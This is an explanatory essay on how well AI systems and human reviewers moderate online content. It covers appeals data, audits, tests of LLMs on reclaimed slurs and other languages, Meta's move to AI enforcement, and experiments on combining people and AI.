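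The final law may not include the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft by the member states left it out. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved its own text of the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a final law. A document from the Council of the EU (2026) lists the regulations that the package would amend, and the DSA is not among them.

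### What reversed decisions can show

The share of decisions overturned on appeal is an unreliable test of human review. Reviewers may overturn many decisions even when the first decisions were sound, or few even when the system works badly.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and users appeal 10% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the rest. That gives 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. If the reviewers always decide correctly, they reverse 5,000 of the 14,500 appealed removals, or 34%, although only 5% of all removals were mistakes. Now suppose that automation bias makes the reviewers miss half of the justified appeals. The reversal rate falls to 17%, which makes the platform's removals seem more accurate even though the only change is that reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

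Disputes that reach an out-of-court body are an even more selective sample, because many users give up after the platform rejects their complaint or never learn that they have another option. A high reversal rate among these disputes would show that the platform had rejected some valid complaints, but not how many of its other decisions were wrong.

Appeals also skew heavily toward complaints of wrongful removal. Douek told Hendrix about a quarterly report from the Oversight Board in which appeals from people who wanted their own posts back outnumbered appeals against other people's posts by 20 to one. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts. Those in most danger may also be the least likely to complain. The woman may be afraid that a report will provoke her former partner, and she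 can't report his comment at all if he posted it somewhere she doesn't look.

Douek doubts the value of such appeals more generally. She argued that hardly anyone gains from reviewing a decision about a Facebook post six months after it went up. That seems true of a joke about the news, but it is less true for someone who has lost an account with ten years of photographs and messages, or who can't warn her friends because the platform has classed her as the author of a threat.

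### Audits of whole systems

Green proposes moving the main check from individual decisions to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. He argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it.

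For a platform, the nearest equivalent would be an independent audit. Auditors could draw a sample from all decisions, including those nobody contested, and give well-informed people enough time to judge them. They could then compare error rates between languages, or between posts that a person reviewed and posts that software handled alone.

A random sample would work badly for rare harms. In the opening example, the classifier missed 1,000 violations and left about 9.9 million posts unflagged. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would contain about one violation, too few for a reliable estimate. Auditors would have to sample more heavily where missed harm is likely, for instance among comments on the accounts of people who have reported threats, and then weight the results to estimate the total. They would also need access to private data that the platform and its users have good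 reasons to protect.

An audit can show that a system misses threats in one language twice as often as in another, but not how many wrongful removals would be acceptable to prevent one missed threat. Someone still has to decide how heavily the escalation formula should weigh each kind of error. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) similarly describes moderation as a matter of proportionality, which weighs speech against other interests, and of probability, since some errors are inevitable. Systemic oversight makes these choices visible, but people with different values will still disagree about them.

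### Chosen juries and community moderators

One proposal is to give the people affected more weight in the verdict. Venire, the tool that recommends panels of moderators, predicts how each moderator would vote. A similar model could learn how each of many different annotators judges posts and predict the verdict of a jury with a chosen composition.

Take the pupils who call a disabled classmate "the lamp". Suppose that 20% of a platform's annotators are disabled, that 80% of them would call the insult harmful, and that 25% of the other annotators would. An ordinary average is

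0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.36

so the majority permits the post. If disabled people hold half the seats on the jury, the expected share is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525

and a narrow majority forbids it. The insult and the predicted opinions are the same in both cases. Only the composition of the jury has changed.

This approach is attractive because it requires the platform to state whose judgement counts, whereas averaging over whichever annotators it hired hides that choice. But the platform still picks the jury, and other users could object to its choice. The jurors also never see the post, so they can't correct the model if it predicts their judgements wrongly. Talat and colleagues made a similar complaint about the crowdworkers behind Delphi.

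In community moderation, people make the decisions. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, interviewed and observed 26 moderators and 13 members across 13 online communities. The moderators often adapted rules to the community's purpose. For example, one forum banned self-promotion except on "Promo Friday". Before removing a post, moderators commonly looked at the writer's profile, earlier posts and neighbouring threads. Many found coaching members and reinforcing norms the most meaningful part of their work, but removing harmful content left them little time for it.

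The study was a joint project with Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, and looked for places where AI could help. Some of its participants came from communities that already worked well. Volunteers in a badly divided forum might use the same freedom to protect their friends.

Very large platforms have tried community moderation too. Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, has a Disciplinary Committee of users who review content. *Shifting platform governance* (Shang, 2026) connects the committee to legal pressure and the volume of posts. *Regulation by users* (Qiu and Luo, 2026) found that community moderators on Douyin saw themselves as custodians of the platform, but in practice did small, separate tasks in a system that algorithms coordinated. Users who do this work make decisions about posts without necessarily gaining a say over the rules.

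Users don't always judge well either. Global Neighbours' *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* describes reviewers who widely approved unverified claims because they "raised awareness". In one case, 65% approved a video that accused a town government of failing to install a promised fence. A dissenting user suggested consulting official statements or professional media reports. Official statements would be a poor guide if the town government wrote them, so neither the crowd nor the authority was an obviously reliable judge. The article's origin is uncertain, and a few examples can't show how often such mistakes happen.

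### Which decisions users accept

A decision can be correct and still seem illegitimate to the person it affects. Green cites research from 2018 in which people found algorithmic decisions less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and felt dehumanised when an algorithm evaluated them. That research predates today's LLMs and didn't focus on moderation, so users may feel differently about a moderation decision that comes with a fluent, LLM-written explanation.

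If people prefer a human decision, platforms have a reason to provide one even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Critics worry that a reviewer who approves every suggestion could make users more willing to accept a faulty system, the false sense of security that Green describes. The custodians of Douyin suggest that participation can have a similar effect on the participants, who may feel responsible for a platform whose rules they don't control. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about errors, though they can reveal things an audit misses, such as whether users feel that anyone considered their reasons.

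### Making the safeguard stronger

Defenders of shared decisions accept many of these criticisms but reject the conclusion that human review is mostly for show. When people forgot to fasten their seat belts, car makers added warning lights. Similarly, reviewers who follow the machine too readily may need a better review process.

The simplest change is to hide the machine's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded her own view. If the two differ, she or a colleague can look again. This takes longer, so it suits serious cases better than spam. The platform could also show arguments on both sides instead of a single suggestion.

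Sekwenz and colleagues tested that second idea with 450 people, who used a copy of a platform's form to report posts that were illegal under German law. Some had no AI help, some saw one suggested legal category with a short reason, and some saw arguments for and against several categories. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong, such as by suggesting a plausible but incorrect category. In those cases, people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion saved time when it was right, but it didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports and could make them worse.

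This is encouraging, but the participants were ordinary users who saw a feed of 12 posts, only two of them illegal. A moderator near the end of a shift might skip the arguments. Experiments on whether people and machines make better decisions together are a broader test.

Platforms can also measure automation bias in their own queues. They could take old posts that a careful panel has already judged and mix them in with new ones, showing reviewers a wrong suggestion on some and no suggestion on others. If reviewers judge 80 in 100 correctly without a suggestion and 50 in 100 with a wrong one, the wrong suggestions have caused 30 more errors per 100 posts. The test should also include right suggestions, because a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would catch all the wrong ones. Repeating the test with different time limits would show how much longer reviews improve accuracy.

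Such tests would supply much of the evidence that Green wants before anyone relies on human oversight. They would also make it harder to put all the blame on a moderator. If a company knew that its reviewers, given 30 seconds per post, missed half of the machine's mistakes, it could hardly treat one more miss as a personal failing. And if reviewers could report a bad rule or a missing account history, and someone had to respond, their work on single cases could begin to change upstream decisions.

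Defenders and critics still disagree about what to do when the tests go badly. Green would improve the algorithm or stop using it. A court can stop by returning to bail hearings without risk scores, but a platform as large as Facebook can't go back to having people read everything unless it hires far more of them or becomes much smaller.

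## Can current systems judge content in context?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that current systems can judge content in context only some of the time. LLMs seem to handle context better than an older scoring tool, but they still misread many reclaimed slurs and jokes, and their accuracy varies between languages. The most detailed of these tests used models from 2024, so newer models may do better. Meta has given much of its human review work to LLMs but hasn't published enough about its own tests for outsiders to check the results.

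### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs make a good test because their meaning depends heavily on who is speaking to whom. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a misogynistic one. About half came from Twitter and the rest from existing research datasets. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

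The researchers gave these posts to four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). They also tested Perspective API, a widely used older tool that its makers are retiring.

A system could get 59% of the posts right by calling every one of them reclaimed. Chance and Chang therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

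κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the system agrees with the annotators' majority, and pₑ is the share on which it would agree if it assigned the same number of each label at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If a system labels half the posts as reclaimed, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.5, so agreeing with the majority on 65% of posts gives a kappa of 0.3.

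Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. Systems built for moderation scored little differently from the others.

WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, so its result may be a poor guide to how well a purpose-built moderator could do. LlamaGuard 3's result is more troubling because the model misapplied a reasonable rule. Its policy forbids content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for their personal characteristics. A reclaimed slur does neither, but the model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur at high rates. It therefore failed at the one thing that supporters of automated moderation say a machine has to do, which is to apply the written rule. Omni-Moderation made mistakes in both directions.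 It often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but scored many derogatory uses of the misogynistic slur close to zero for hate.

The annotators, however, were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often doesn't know. The samples are also small. With 100 posts per slur, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. And the models were compared with members of the community, who know the word well, whereas a hurried reviewer in another country might do no better than the models.

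### Adding a definition

To test whether clearer rules would reduce models' misreadings, Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 then agreed more with the annotators. Llama 3 and WildChat also changed their labels, but more of the changes were wrong than right. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard did not benefit because their policies were not part of the prompt in these tests.

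The researchers gave ShieldGemma an added statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy. Its F1 score, which combines how many reclaimed posts it recognised with how often it was right to call a post reclaimed, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the model's average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rule fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two kinds of post apart. That seems slightly harsh, since the gap between the two averages widened by 0.07, but a platform that made this change would still risk missing more abuse.

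The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Without them, the explanations differed from slur to slur and mentioned details such as emoji or an affectionate tone. When the prompt included the definitions, the explanations for all three slurs repeated many of its words, such as "camaraderie" and "pride". An explanation that repeats the policy is therefore weak evidence that the model applied it, but a moderator who checks the verdict, or a user who receives the explanation with a removal notice, could easily take it as stronger evidence than it is.

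### Jokes, quotations and missing context

*Moderating Harm* (2025) compared human reviewers with GPT, Gemini and Claude on YouTube comments. The models flagged jokes and exaggerations that the reviewers considered harmless. GPT flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which is an ordinary thing to write under a music video. Gemini flagged "2:33 too much jiggling".

The second mistake is harder to interpret. The number looks like a time in the video, and the comment could be about a dancer's body or a shaky camera. Neither a reader nor a model can tell which from the text alone. *Moderating Harm* observes that LLMs often err on the side of flagging when they aren't given the conversation or the platform's norms. Giving the model the video might help more than using a better model.

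Some rules can't be applied without judging a writer's purpose. The social network Bluesky defines a rude post as crude or disrespectful "without constructive purpose", so whether swearing breaks the rule may depend on whether it is aimed at a stranger or part of useful criticism. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares models on Bluesky's labels and also counts the posts that the model providers' content filters flagged and the replies that ran over the length limit. Other tests should do the same. If a provider's filter blocks the most violent posts before the model can judge them, leaving those posts out of a test will make the model look more useful than it is.

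For the woman who posted a screenshot of her former partner's threat, it matters most that a system can recognize quotation. Chance and Chang asked their models to classify how each slur was used in its post, with eight options that included quotation, sarcasm and counter speech. The added definitions made most models more accurate overall but less accurate on the misogynistic slur, on which they had been most accurate before. WildChat ended up using only three of the eight options across all the posts.

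A platform can also ask the woman what she meant. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for letting people who appeal add context, for instance that a post was satire or condemned what it showed. The Board has pushed Meta to build such features and says they already help millions of users. The woman could explain that she was the target. But her former partner could also claim that his threat was a joke, so the system would have to weigh these explanations instead of just believing them. She would also get the chance to explain only after the platform had taken her warning down.

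There is less evidence on coded language. Meta says its newer systems can adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and the slang of small subcultures, but its announcement gives no figures. A fair test would need expressions that became insults after the model's training ended, like the pupils' use of "the lamp" for a disabled classmate, because the model may identify older insults only because they appeared in its training data.

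### Other languages

A model's average score across many languages can hide a failure in one of them. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested hate speech detection in Southeast Asian languages. Most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open-source models struggled in Tamil and Tagalog. After further training on labelled hate speech from social media, all the open-source models flagged fewer posts by mistake, but performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. A platform that improves its model for one language therefore needs to retest it in the others.

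*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier work that found similar gaps. In one project, native speakers who knew the regional culture labelled hateful and abusive posts in 15 African languages, and the models' performance depended heavily on the language.

The same paper points out that people in multilingual societies often switch languages within a sentence or write one language in another's script, and that most safety evaluations contain no such text. A platform could do well on separate tests of Hindi and English and still misread a Hindi threat typed in Latin letters with a few English words. Meta's claim to cover the languages of 98% of people online doesn't show how its systems handle messages like that.

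### When models agree

Chance and Chang ran each post through each model three times. Each model's explanations were almost identical across runs, and those from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat were essentially the same word for word. A model can be this consistent and still be wrong every time. Different models also gave similar explanations, even when they reached opposite verdicts, which suggests that they define slur reclamation in broadly the same way but differ in which posts they count as examples.

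Counting how many of an LLM's verdicts change when a platform rewords its policy is a harder test than repeating the same prompt. Neumann and colleagues want this kind of check. Chance and Chang cite research in which changes to capitalisation, punctuation or the order of examples altered how well LLMs classified text.

Agreement between models can also mislead, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose that two models each judge 80% of posts correctly and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 64% of posts and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If the platform sends every disagreement to an accurate reviewer, only the 4% will be misjudged. If the models instead agree on 95% of posts but each is still right on only 80%, both will be wrong on 17.5%, and none of those posts will reach the reviewer. Two models trained on similar text could easily share mistakes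 in this way.

### Tests of common sense and empathy

A common-sense test usually supplies all the relevant facts along with a question about them. For example, a woman has kept her new address secret, and the man who threatened her compliments her curtains. What must he have found out? A current model would probably answer correctly. But on a platform nobody asks that question, so the software first has to identify the compliment as possibly important and find the earlier threat. A perfect score on the test would show only that the model can connect the two when they are presented together.

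Delphi's high score had a related weakness because most of its test questions briefly described a situation and already included whatever the researchers thought relevant.

Ratings of AI empathy are even less relevant to moderation. In a typical study, people read replies from a chatbot and from a person, and rate how caring each one seems. This measures how the words affect a reader, not whether the system can recognise unstated distress or predict what would hurt someone, as a moderator must. Suppose people rate a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager as warmer than a counsellor's. That is useful to know if the platform has already decided to reply. But if the teenager has only posted about giving his guitar to his brother, he gets no reply unless the software first recognises the post as a possible warning.

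A better test of this ability would present the same post in two different contexts. For example, a teenager writes that he is giving away his guitar, either after weeks of posting that nobody would miss him or after buying a new guitar. The system passes only if it offers help in the first case and leaves him alone in the second.

### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta began shifting review work to AI well before its newest systems arrived. WYSU (2025), a public radio station, reported in late May that the company was relying more on AI to enforce its content rules. According to the trade site TechRound, Meta claimed in its integrity report for early 2025 that LLMs already outperformed human moderators in selected policy areas. The LLMs also took posts out of the review queue when they were confident the posts were harmless.

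In March 2026 Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Meta said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently performed better than its current methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied Meta's moderators.

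Besides the test on sexual solicitation, Meta's early published results mostly concerned fraud. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. In another case, AI prevented an account takeover after it detected a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these alone would have looked harmless to a reviewer. Connecting such signals is a kind of judgement in context, and software may well be better at it than people. But all the context was in the account's own records, and none of the published results involved satire, slurs or threats.

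The Financial Times reported in June that Meta plans to move over 90% of the review of some content to AI by the end of 2026. According to heise online's summary of that report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the change could save billions of dollars, but Meta denies that money is the reason and says it wants better quality.

LLMs had already taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, but accounts of the report disagree about when. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the change to 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) dates it to 2026. If The Decoder is right, Meta automated half of this work before it promised in March to wait for consistently better results, though it may have used earlier systems that it thought met that standard.

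The models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers. Meta had been using Google's Gemini, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Insiders complained that the change was happening too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few measures of their performance. Meta disputes the last point.

Meta's moderation staff also worked at a company that was planning large job cuts. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), published in August, describes scenarios that would have shrunk some teams by up to 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but called off a second round planned for November. It declined to say which teams the most drastic scenarios covered, so these figures don't show how many people it removed from moderation.

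*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian for its November report. They said some moderation teams had two-thirds or even half of their former staff, and one insider had tried to contact certain teams and learned that they no longer existed. They said the AI often removed permitted posts and had particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. Users also now found it harder to get mistakes corrected, according to the employees, even if they knew someone at Meta.

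Meta replied that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. That is a rise from about 18 a month to about 110.

### Why neither side's figures settle the matter

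Meta hasn't published the design of its tests, and an average improvement of 13% could include much worse performance on one type of content. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 about spam and 10 about threats. If AI makes 72 mistakes about spam and 15 about threats, its total of 87 is 13% lower, but it makes 50% more mistakes about threats.

The figures also depend on who decided what counted as a mistake. A careful panel with access to account histories might give a different result from ordinary reviewers, whose past decisions helped train the models. Meta used the same two percentages in June and November, although it was changing models in between, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

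Meta does publish one error rate. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter. Because this is a share of all content, the error rate among removals could be much higher. If users produced 200 billion items and Meta removed 1 billion of them, almost 200 million of those removals, or nearly a fifth, could be wrong and the estimate would still be true.

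Meta's estimates of how much forbidden material people see have a different weakness, because they depend on how someone labels a sample of posts. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, apparently because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and procedures. Meta now plans to use AI to help with these measurements. If the AI that labels the sample misses the same veiled threats as the AI that enforces the rules, the estimate will omit them too.

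The evidence from critics has its own gaps. Repro Uncensored's numbers may have risen because Meta closed more accounts wrongly, because more people had heard of the group, or because tense political events led to more posts of the kind that get accounts closed. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 657 takedowns without knowing how many accounts Meta closed in total and how many of those had broken a rule. Employees who deal with complaints also see far more failures than successes. What they describe still helps show what kinds of mistakes occur, and their remark about languages fits the published research, but their evidence can't show whether people made fewer of those mistakes before.

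### What an adequate test would measure

Researchers would need to give the same posts to the AI and to reviewers working at their normal speed. A panel of native speakers with the relevant background and plenty of time would then decide which verdicts were right, without knowing which came from the AI. For reclaimed slurs, the panel should come from the community concerned. Its members won't always agree, so a fair standard is whether the AI agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another.

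The results should show wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and level of severity. Mixed-language posts should be a separate group. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, researchers need roughly 380 forbidden posts for each combination of language and severity, or about 57,000 for 50 languages and three levels of severity. Meta could assemble such a collection, but few outside researchers could, so an independent test would probably depend on access to Meta's data.

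Some of the posts should come in pairs that differ only in context, such as the man's original threat and the woman's screenshot of it. A system that removes both or keeps both gets one of the two verdicts right, but it should score zero for the pair because it hasn't distinguished between them.

The test should also vary how much context the system receives. Researchers could present "Love the new curtains" by itself, then with the earlier threat, and then with the whole history of both accounts. If the AI detects the danger only when researchers place the threat beside the comment, the platform should improve its search before it pays for a better model. If the AI misses the danger even then, a person should review the case. Giving human reviewers the same three versions would show whether they do any better than the AI with the context the platform normally shows them.

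## Do people and machines decide better together?

People usually make better decisions with AI than without it. In experiments, however, people and AI together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. Researchers call an improvement over people alone augmentation, and an improvement over both people alone and AI alone synergy. If the law requires a person to decide complaints, augmentation is a good enough reason to give that person AI help. A platform that could leave the decision to software needs synergy to justify combining the two, because otherwise it would make fewer mistakes by using only the better one.

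### The general experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

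g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a correction that matters only for small samples. If reviewers judge 100 posts each and the standard deviation of their scores is 10, a g of 0.5 means that one group averages about five more correct verdicts than the other.

For augmentation, the average g was 0.64, or about six more correct verdicts in this example. For synergy, it was −0.23, or about two fewer than the better of the two alone. The loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as moderators do when they keep or remove a post. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

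The effect of combining people and AI depended largely on which was better at the task alone. The combination outperformed people alone when they were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

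The same pattern appears in newer experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a g of 0.53 for augmentation, from 1,955 results in 420 papers, and −0.35 for synergy. The synergy figure covers only the 171 results, from 54 experiments, that came with a score for AI alone, and researchers who test AI alone may tend to choose tasks that it does well. Without eight outlying experiments, the synergy figure is −0.20, so the change from −0.23 in 2024 to −0.35 is not good evidence that people and AI now work together less well.

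AI agents did nearly all the work of the update. They searched 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers and an agent built on another company's model each checked samples of 30 papers at every stage. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. That is reassuring, but if one paper in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would miss them all about 4% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

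The update covers only peer-reviewed work in English. Gains over people alone were larger in its smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to how well any particular moderation team would perform.

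### Advice on every case, or separate cases

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A moderator who accepts or rejects an AI suggestion on every post works this way. Large platforms mostly split cases between software and people instead.

Splitting cases between people and software can produce synergy even if people are worse than the software overall. Suppose the software is right on 99% of the easy posts, which make up 95% of the total, and on 60% of the hard ones. Alone, it misjudges 2.95% of all posts. Reviewers are right on 94% of the easy posts and 85% of the hard ones, so alone they would misjudge 6.45%. If the software handles the easy posts and sends the hard ones to the reviewers, together they misjudge 1.7%. This works only if the software can identify which posts are hard.

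The meta-analyses contain little evidence on this arrangement. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their four results averaged 0.22, with a margin of error from a substantial loss to a large gain. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy than those without. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

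Even these results mostly concern parts of a task. They offer some support for letting software search two account histories while a reviewer decides what a comment means, but much less for letting software decide which comments a reviewer sees.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method for that second arrangement. Experts evaluate a sample of AI answers, and the organisation uses their evaluations to choose a rule for releasing some answers and escalating the rest. The aim is to automate as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a set limit.

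The stricter the limit on errors, the more answers experts have to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong, they would have to check about 300 random ones and find no mistakes. For a limit of 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000, again without finding a mistake. Rare but grave mistakes, such as missed death threats, would need their own limit and sample.

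### Keyword rules for a model

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a way of splitting moderation cases in advance. Most of the 240 crowdworkers they recruited wrote keyword rules for a model that detects toxic comments. Under a rule for the word "you", for instance, the system would report a comment only if it contained "you" and the model classified it as toxic. The other participants wrote plain keyword rules, which reported every comment that contained the word. Many Reddit moderators already use such rules.

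The researchers measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. They had trained the model on Wikipedia comments. When tested on other Wikipedia comments, the rules and the model together were more precise than the model alone or plain keywords, although the participants weren't professional moderators. "You" was a useful rule because the model could often tell a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word.

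On Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to the model, people's rules still made the model more precise, but the combination did no better than plain keywords. The model may even have misled people. More than half of the participants who saw its verdicts chose a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly, compared with fewer than a third of those who worked without the model. Participants who also saw a list of the words the model relied on most produced less precise sets of rules than people who had no model.

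The model is far older than today's LLMs, which might perform better on Reddit comments. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers ignored every comment the rules didn't cover, so they didn't measure how much abuse the system missed. Lai and colleagues proposed the method for large numbers of relatively low-stakes decisions, and their results don't support using it to find threats.

### Flags on Wikipedia

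Wikipedia provides evidence from real moderation, as its volunteers check lists of recent edits and undo the damaging ones. A tool called RCFilters adds coloured flags to edits that a machine learning system scores as likely enough to be damaging. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied the tool in 23 language editions by comparing edits that scored just below a threshold with edits that scored just above it. These edits are of almost the same quality, so if volunteers undo many more of the flagged ones, the flag is probably the reason.

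| Flag | Share undone just below the threshold | Share undone just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | about 6% | about 17% |
| Likely damaging | about 25% | about 47% |
| Very likely damaging | about 73% | about 80% |

The figures are estimates for the English edition. The estimate for the highest threshold is the least reliable, because in some editions bots automatically undo edits at that score.

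The flags either helped volunteers find damage they would have overlooked or led them to undo harmless edits. To find out which, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person reversed the volunteer's decision. If volunteers were following wrong flags, these reversals should have become more common. For edits by people without an account, they instead fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% of undone edits at the "likely damaging" threshold. The researchers found no clear change for registered editors without a profile page, who are often newcomers.

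This suggests that the flags mostly helped, but the test is weak. A third person has to notice a bad decision before reversing it, and someone who sees the same flag may be less willing to object. The study also can't show whether Wikipedia as a whole had less damage after it introduced the tool.

The flags also changed whose edits volunteers undid. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, volunteers undid 33.5% of edits by people without an account and 15.5% of those by registered users. Just above it, where edits were flagged, they undid 50.2% and 44.5%. Volunteers apparently gave registered users the benefit of the doubt when there was no flag.

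Flags had the opposite effect for profile pages, widening the gap between registered editors with and without one. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a flag raised the share of edits undone from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. The scoring system is also biased against people without accounts, so similar treatment after a flag doesn't mean everyone was equally likely to be flagged.

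### Taking away the machine or the people

We can also learn what each party contributes by seeing what happens without it. Wikipedia's ClueBot NG, a program that removes obvious vandalism by itself, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found in *When the Levee Breaks* that bad edits took almost twice as long to undo during these outages, though people and other programs did eventually undo them. The bot's main contribution was therefore speed, which matters more when an edit reveals someone's home address than when it adds a silly word.

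When the pandemic led YouTube to send reviewers home in 2020, it had to choose between removing fewer videos and letting software remove many that nobody had checked. It chose the software, as it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* give the figures for removals and appeals.

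| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both periods, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second, as would be expected if reviewers had previously been stopping many of the software's mistakes. YouTube also said that in a normal quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged, which is probably the best evidence from this episode that they were doing useful work.

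The figures don't show how much accuracy YouTube lost from having fewer reviewers, because it changed several other things at once. For violent extremism and child safety, it chose to accept more wrongful removals, and removals in these areas more than tripled. This lower threshold for removal would have caused more mistakes even with every reviewer at work. YouTube also stopped giving most users a strike, or formal penalty, for videos that software had removed without review, so they had less reason to appeal. It assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have affected how many it decided in time for the report.

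The two quarters are also hard to compare. In June 2020, Google, which owns YouTube, stopped counting appeals against actions other than removal, such as age restrictions. Removals also vary a good deal in ordinary times. YouTube removed 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, so removals rose 27% from a year earlier, compared with 87% from the previous quarter. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different kinds of videos.

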